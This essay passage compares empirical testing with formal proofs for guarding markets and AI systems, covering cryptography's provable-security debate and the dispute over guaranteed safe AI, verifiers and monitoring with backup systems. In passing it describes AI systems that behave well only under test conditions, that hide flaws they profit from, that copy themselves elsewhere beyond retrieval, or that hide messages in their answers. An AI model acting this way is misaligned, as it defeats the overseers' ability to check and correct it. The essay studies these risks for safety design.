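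Suppose one possible report in a million breaks a rule. A simulation that tries 10,000 random reports has a 1% chance of finding it. An agent that tries a million has a 63% chance, and an agent that can reason backwards from the rules may need only one attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT in detail for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

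Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That inference is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time. The result also stops applying if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around cars that they know will give way.

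Computation can put an upper limit on manipulation when a theorem narrows down which false reports need checking. In the residency match, theory allowed Roth and Peranson to check only shortened lists instead of every possible false list. Without such a theorem, a search can show only that a rule is open to manipulation. Ünver's genetic algorithm found ways to manipulate the London Hospital's scheme, but if it had found none, a better program might still have succeeded.

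AI participants make testing easier in one way. The FCC could not rehearse its 1994 auction with the telephone companies, so Plott used students. A designer who expects AI bidders can run the same models through thousands of trial auctions and instruct them to cheat. But the results are reliable only if the models behave the same way in the real auction. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognise features found only in tests and behave well only when those features are present.

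### Failures that designers can see and survive

Designers also learn from what goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They credit a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering, but the collapses must also have taught engineers a great deal.

A failure helps designers improve the rules only if they notice it and run the market again. The FCC could see the coded bids and the C block bankruptcies, and it changed its rules for later auctions. Other failures, such as an invented bid in a sealed second-price auction, are harder to see. Researchers had to build a detailed model to estimate what the government lost when television owners held back stations, and by then the FCC had finished the only auction of its kind.

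Capable agents can make failures harder to notice, because an agent that profits from a flaw may have a reason to hide it. They can also find flaws faster than designers repair them. If agents find a new flaw every week and the designer takes a month to notice and fix each one, about four flaws are unfixed at any time. Each new version of a model is also in some respects a new participant, so its predecessor's good record may not carry over. The NRMP, by contrast, can infer a good deal about next year's applicants from decades of experience with medical students.

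Some failures may leave no chance to try again. A hospital can recover from a bad match, but a company may be unable to retrieve an AI system that has copied itself onto computers elsewhere. Learning from failure therefore suits markets where each transaction is small, the operator keeps full records and someone can reverse a bad result. An operator can create some of these conditions, for example by limiting what an agent may spend in a day.

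### What proofs have done for cryptography

Cryptographers have always had to assume that intelligent opponents will search for weaknesses, so their experience with proofs is a useful comparison. In provable security, a proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard, such as factoring a large number.

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first posted in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the term "provable security" overstates what the proofs establish. Such a proof shows how to turn an attack on a cryptographic scheme into a solution to a hard problem, and one of their concerns was that this conversion may be very inefficient. Suppose factoring a number takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and converting an attack into a way of factoring multiplies the work by 2⁶⁰. The proof then rules out only attacks that take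 fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, and a laptop could carry out that many within an hour. Like an approximate incentive guarantee, such a proof may be correct and still offer little protection against a capable opponent.

They also pointed out that proofs can contain mistakes and that models can omit possible attacks. The history of RSA, a widely used encryption method, has examples of both. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke a common way of preparing messages for RSA, one that had no security proof. His attack involved sending a server about a million altered messages and noting which ones it rejected as badly formed. Later that year, a new version of the RSA standard recommended that new applications use OAEP, an alternative that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published with a proof in 1994. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in that proof, and other cryptographers repaired it for RSA. That same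 year James Manger showed that an attacker could still read messages if the server revealed which of its checks had failed.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, published a rebuttal to Koblitz and Menezes in 2006 that called their article misleading. Defenders of the field, including Jonathan Katz, argue that precise definitions and proofs improved on the older cycle of publishing a scheme, seeing it broken and patching it. When a scheme with a proof fails, researchers also know where to look, because either the hard problem was easier than they thought or the attacker did something outside the model.

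The RSA history partly supports both sides. The proof had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years, but the repaired version still holds. Manger had to use information the model assumed an attacker would never see. So the proof made one kind of attack much harder, and the remaining danger came from the difference between the model and the software.

An incentive theorem has to assume what participants want, which makes it weaker in one important respect than a cryptographic proof. A cryptographic proof normally allows the attacker any strategy within a limit on computing power, whatever the attacker's reasons. If an AI bidder cares about something other than its own gain, a theorem showing that it will bid honestly no longer applies.

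### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use proofs to protect against AI systems without relying on what those systems want. In their proposal, an AI system does not act on the world directly. A separate checker examines its output first, using three components:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the system's actions would affect the world.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
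- **Verifier.** A program that proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The proof doesn't have to cover how the AI system works internally. This avoids a difficulty that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, raises in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. But he thinks the proposal only moves the difficulty to the world model, which somebody still has to show is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

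Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, answers the critics at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model that correctly predicts that a machine will stay below 50 degrees needn't predict its exact temperature. Agustin Martinez Suñe makes the related point that the guarantee can set a measurable limit on the risk without ruling out every failure.

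DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that would make only DNA provably safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro explained, in a comment on Ammann's article, that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence was on a list approved by a biosafety board. Ammann suggests comparing every protein a virus can produce with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approving the virus only if none of its proteins could help it enter a cell. She accepts that this would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

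Omohundro's version is the easiest to prove because it leaves the difficult biology to the board, which supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the problem has moved. Moving it can still be worthwhile, because an AI system that wants to make a dangerous virus can't do so by misleading the machine about biology.

Ammann also proposes a way to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers. The verifier would have to prove that an answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice could convey at most one bit of information. This would limit the system to the actions in the model, a limit that an incentive theorem can only assume. But few practical problems have exactly one correct answer, and Ammann allows for a weaker version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

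The critics also disagree with her about monitoring. She wants the operator to compare what happens with what the world model predicted, and to switch to a simpler backup system if they differ. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still take over and recover during the next few steps, not that the main system will always be safe. One critic, who had been offered co-authorship of the paper, replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can show when the model is wrong, although this helps only if the backup can act before the harm is done.

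The same critic called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that its supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that it is important. Ammann concedes part of this. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Another commenter thought it unfair to call the agenda "vaporware" less than a year after the paper appeared.

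Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas through a programme that Dalrymple first directed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says that general AI models improved so quickly that the agency stopped investing in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. It put more effort into the tools themselves. Ammann has since taken over the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that its first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

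Proofs have an advantage with computer programs and chip designs, because these are already precise descriptions. The model is closer to the real thing than it is for a virus or a labour market. But some gap remains, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.
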